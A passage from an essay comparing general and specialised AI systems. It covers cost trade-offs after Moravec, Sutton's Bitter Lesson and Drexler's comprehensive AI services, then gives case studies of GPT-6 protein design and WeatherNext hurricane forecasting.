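A task's difficulty also depends on how the company organises its work. The stock calculation in the table is easy because the company keeps its records in one system. A clerk without such a system might have to telephone every warehouse. If the merged company put all its agreements and employment records into one database, with a rule for settling conflicts, a few lines of code could work out the start dates. So a task with no narrow shortcut can gain one when people rearrange the work around it. The effort of rearranging the work belongs in the finding cost.

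### The price of generality

Even when a narrow program is possible, it may not be worth building. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for a task. But if the task changes, the general machine can be reprogrammed, while the specialised one has to be replaced. He was writing about computers such as Deep Blue, whose special chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS at chess, while its general-purpose part could do only 1,000 MIPS. The same choice arises between narrow programs and general AI systems.

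Suppose a company wants to automate N tasks and do each of them u times. A narrow program costs $100,000 to develop for each task and one cent per use. A general system costs $1 million to set up and, following Moravec's ratio, ten cents per use. The total costs are

narrow programs: N × ($100,000 + $0.01 × u)

general system: $1,000,000 + N × $0.10 × u

The prices are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the number of tasks and how often each one comes up:

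| Uses of each task | Narrow program, cost per task | General system, running cost per task | The general system is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,100 | $1,000 | 11 tasks |
| 1 million | $110,000 | $100,000 | 101 tasks |
| 10 million | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | never |

Each use of a narrow program saves nine cents, so the program pays back its $100,000 after about 1.1 million uses. After that it is cheaper, no matter how many tasks there are. If the task changes every year and the company has to rebuild the program each time, the program needs about 1.1 million uses a year to break even.

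Moravec's factor of ten is a round number, and the real factor is much larger for some tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15 per game of chess, which Stockfish can play for almost nothing. At a saving of $15 a game, a $100,000 chess engine would pay for itself in about 6,700 games. If a general system could write a narrow program for $100 instead of $100,000, and each use saved nine cents, the program would pay for itself after about 1,100 uses. A company might then use the general system directly for rare tasks and have it write programs for common ones.

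### General methods and specialised services

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued for another kind of generality in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually work best. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a task into their programs because this helps in the short term and is satisfying. Then computation gets much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it outperforms theirs.

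The examples in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" include Go, where researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search before programs succeeded by searching and learning on a large scale. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks likewise replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

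Sutton uses "general methods" to mean search and learning, which work on many problems, rather than one system that can do everything. One of his examples of success is Deep Blue, which only played chess. His argument therefore helps predict how engineers will build the best chess program, but it gives no reason to expect that the program will also translate. He also allows for some built-in knowledge, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture.

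Cheaper computation does help general systems, though, because development costs don't fall as fast. Suppose the price of computing drops tenfold and programmers' wages stay the same. The narrow program in the example above then saves only 0.9 cents per use, so it needs 11 million uses instead of 1.1 million to pay back its $100,000.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that a world full of very capable AI might not need a single general system. He proposed that AI would develop into a large collection of specialised services. Driving a car and proving a theorem call for different skills, and no service needs all of them. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing to meet new demands. Drexler called this collection "comprehensive AI services", and wrote that "comprehensive" here means in effect the same as "general" in artificial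 general intelligence.

Drexler was mainly concerned with safety. Engineers can test separate parts, reuse the reliable ones and have one system check another. This is harder when a single self-modifying agent has every ability. He also thought such an agent would offer little extra value, since customers want translations and designs and don't care what kind of system produces them.

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Since then, developers have put far more skills into single models than his proposal suggests, though these models often work by calling other programs or writing new ones, which is close to what he described. His proposal also still requires general ability, most of it in the service that develops new services, which has to interpret any request and produce something that works. For the email about the job, one service could check the calendar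 and another could write the reply, but the service that Drexler includes for coordinating the others would still need the information that the recipient was thinking of leaving.

### Proteins

Proteins now allow a direct comparison between general and specialised AI systems. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into. Biologists have specialised AI models for designing shapes, choosing amino acid sequences and predicting how a sequence will fold. OpenAI also trained a model specially on proteins for its earlier work, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. In November 2026 it reported results from its general GPT-6 models.

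In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to design small proteins that would attach to them. A specialised model then proposed the amino acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Of those 35, 18 attached to one target and only 1 to another.

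The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher success rates. We can't tell from this which system is better. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI* that the rate depends on how strictly a team selects its candidates and on what it counts as attachment. The 10.9% also came from a general model working with several specialised ones.

Computer tests give a cleaner comparison. The table combines figures from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The general model is GPT-6.2 for fitting a small molecule and an unreleased OpenAI model for the other tasks.

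| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general model was ahead on three of these tasks and far behind on the fourth, structure prediction. That task made AlphaFold famous, and Goldfeder and colleagues had used it as an example of what specialist systems do best. But general models are improving at it, from a score of 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026).

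General models also have an advantage that these scores don't measure. A specialised model accepts particular kinds of input, and using it for something else may require new software or more training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes researchers switching GPT-6.2 from one task to another by changing the written instructions. They could also add a fact they already knew, such as which two atoms formed a bond. Moravec's point about reprogramming applies here, although researchers can now reprogram the model with a sentence.

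Scientists disagree about how much the models understand. Some suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, and OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used. One experiment provides some evidence against simple copying. GPT-6.2 had to write new sequences for known small proteins, and of the 123 designs that attached to their targets, 38 matched the original sequence at only 30 to 50% of positions.

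UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports another success for general models. Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, found that the latest Claude models were better than specialised protein language models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. But Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, said that key stages still needed specialised systems. The structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialised systems to stay ahead on most individual tasks.

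Adding a specialised skill to a general model can weaken its other abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pass information about a protein to a specialised network, which then produced the protein's structure. After this training, the model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' warning that tasks can compete for a network's capacity, although a different training method might avoid the loss.

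### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting shows how well a specialised system can do without the obstacles of office work. The goal is clear, which is to predict where a storm will be and how strong. The system can learn from decades of weather records, and anyone can check a forecast within days.

*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from a model called WeatherNext are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which can give an extra day of warning. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a preliminary analysis of 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. WeatherNext's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model.

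The model also takes little compute to run. The physics-based model simulates the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026). Developing WeatherNext took far more resources. Google trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms, using a baseline supplied by physics-based models.

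The result shows that some breadth can help within a field, but not that a specialist beats a general system such as GPT-6, because both of these systems are specialised. Forecasters traditionally needed separate approaches for a storm's path and its strength, because the path depends on global air currents and the strength on small-scale processes near the centre. WeatherNext predicts both. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, says it is the same model Google uses for everyday weather (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

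Human specialists still make the official hurricane forecasts. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says that a single model's prediction can change wildly from one run to the next, so forecasters use their judgement to choose and blend several. That judgement hasn't made them more accurate than the best model on average. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by September 2026, Google's model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Deciding whether to evacuate a town is a different kind of task. The decision depends on roads, hospitals and whether people will believe the warning, and nobody can replay the storm to find out whether a different decision would have saved more lives.
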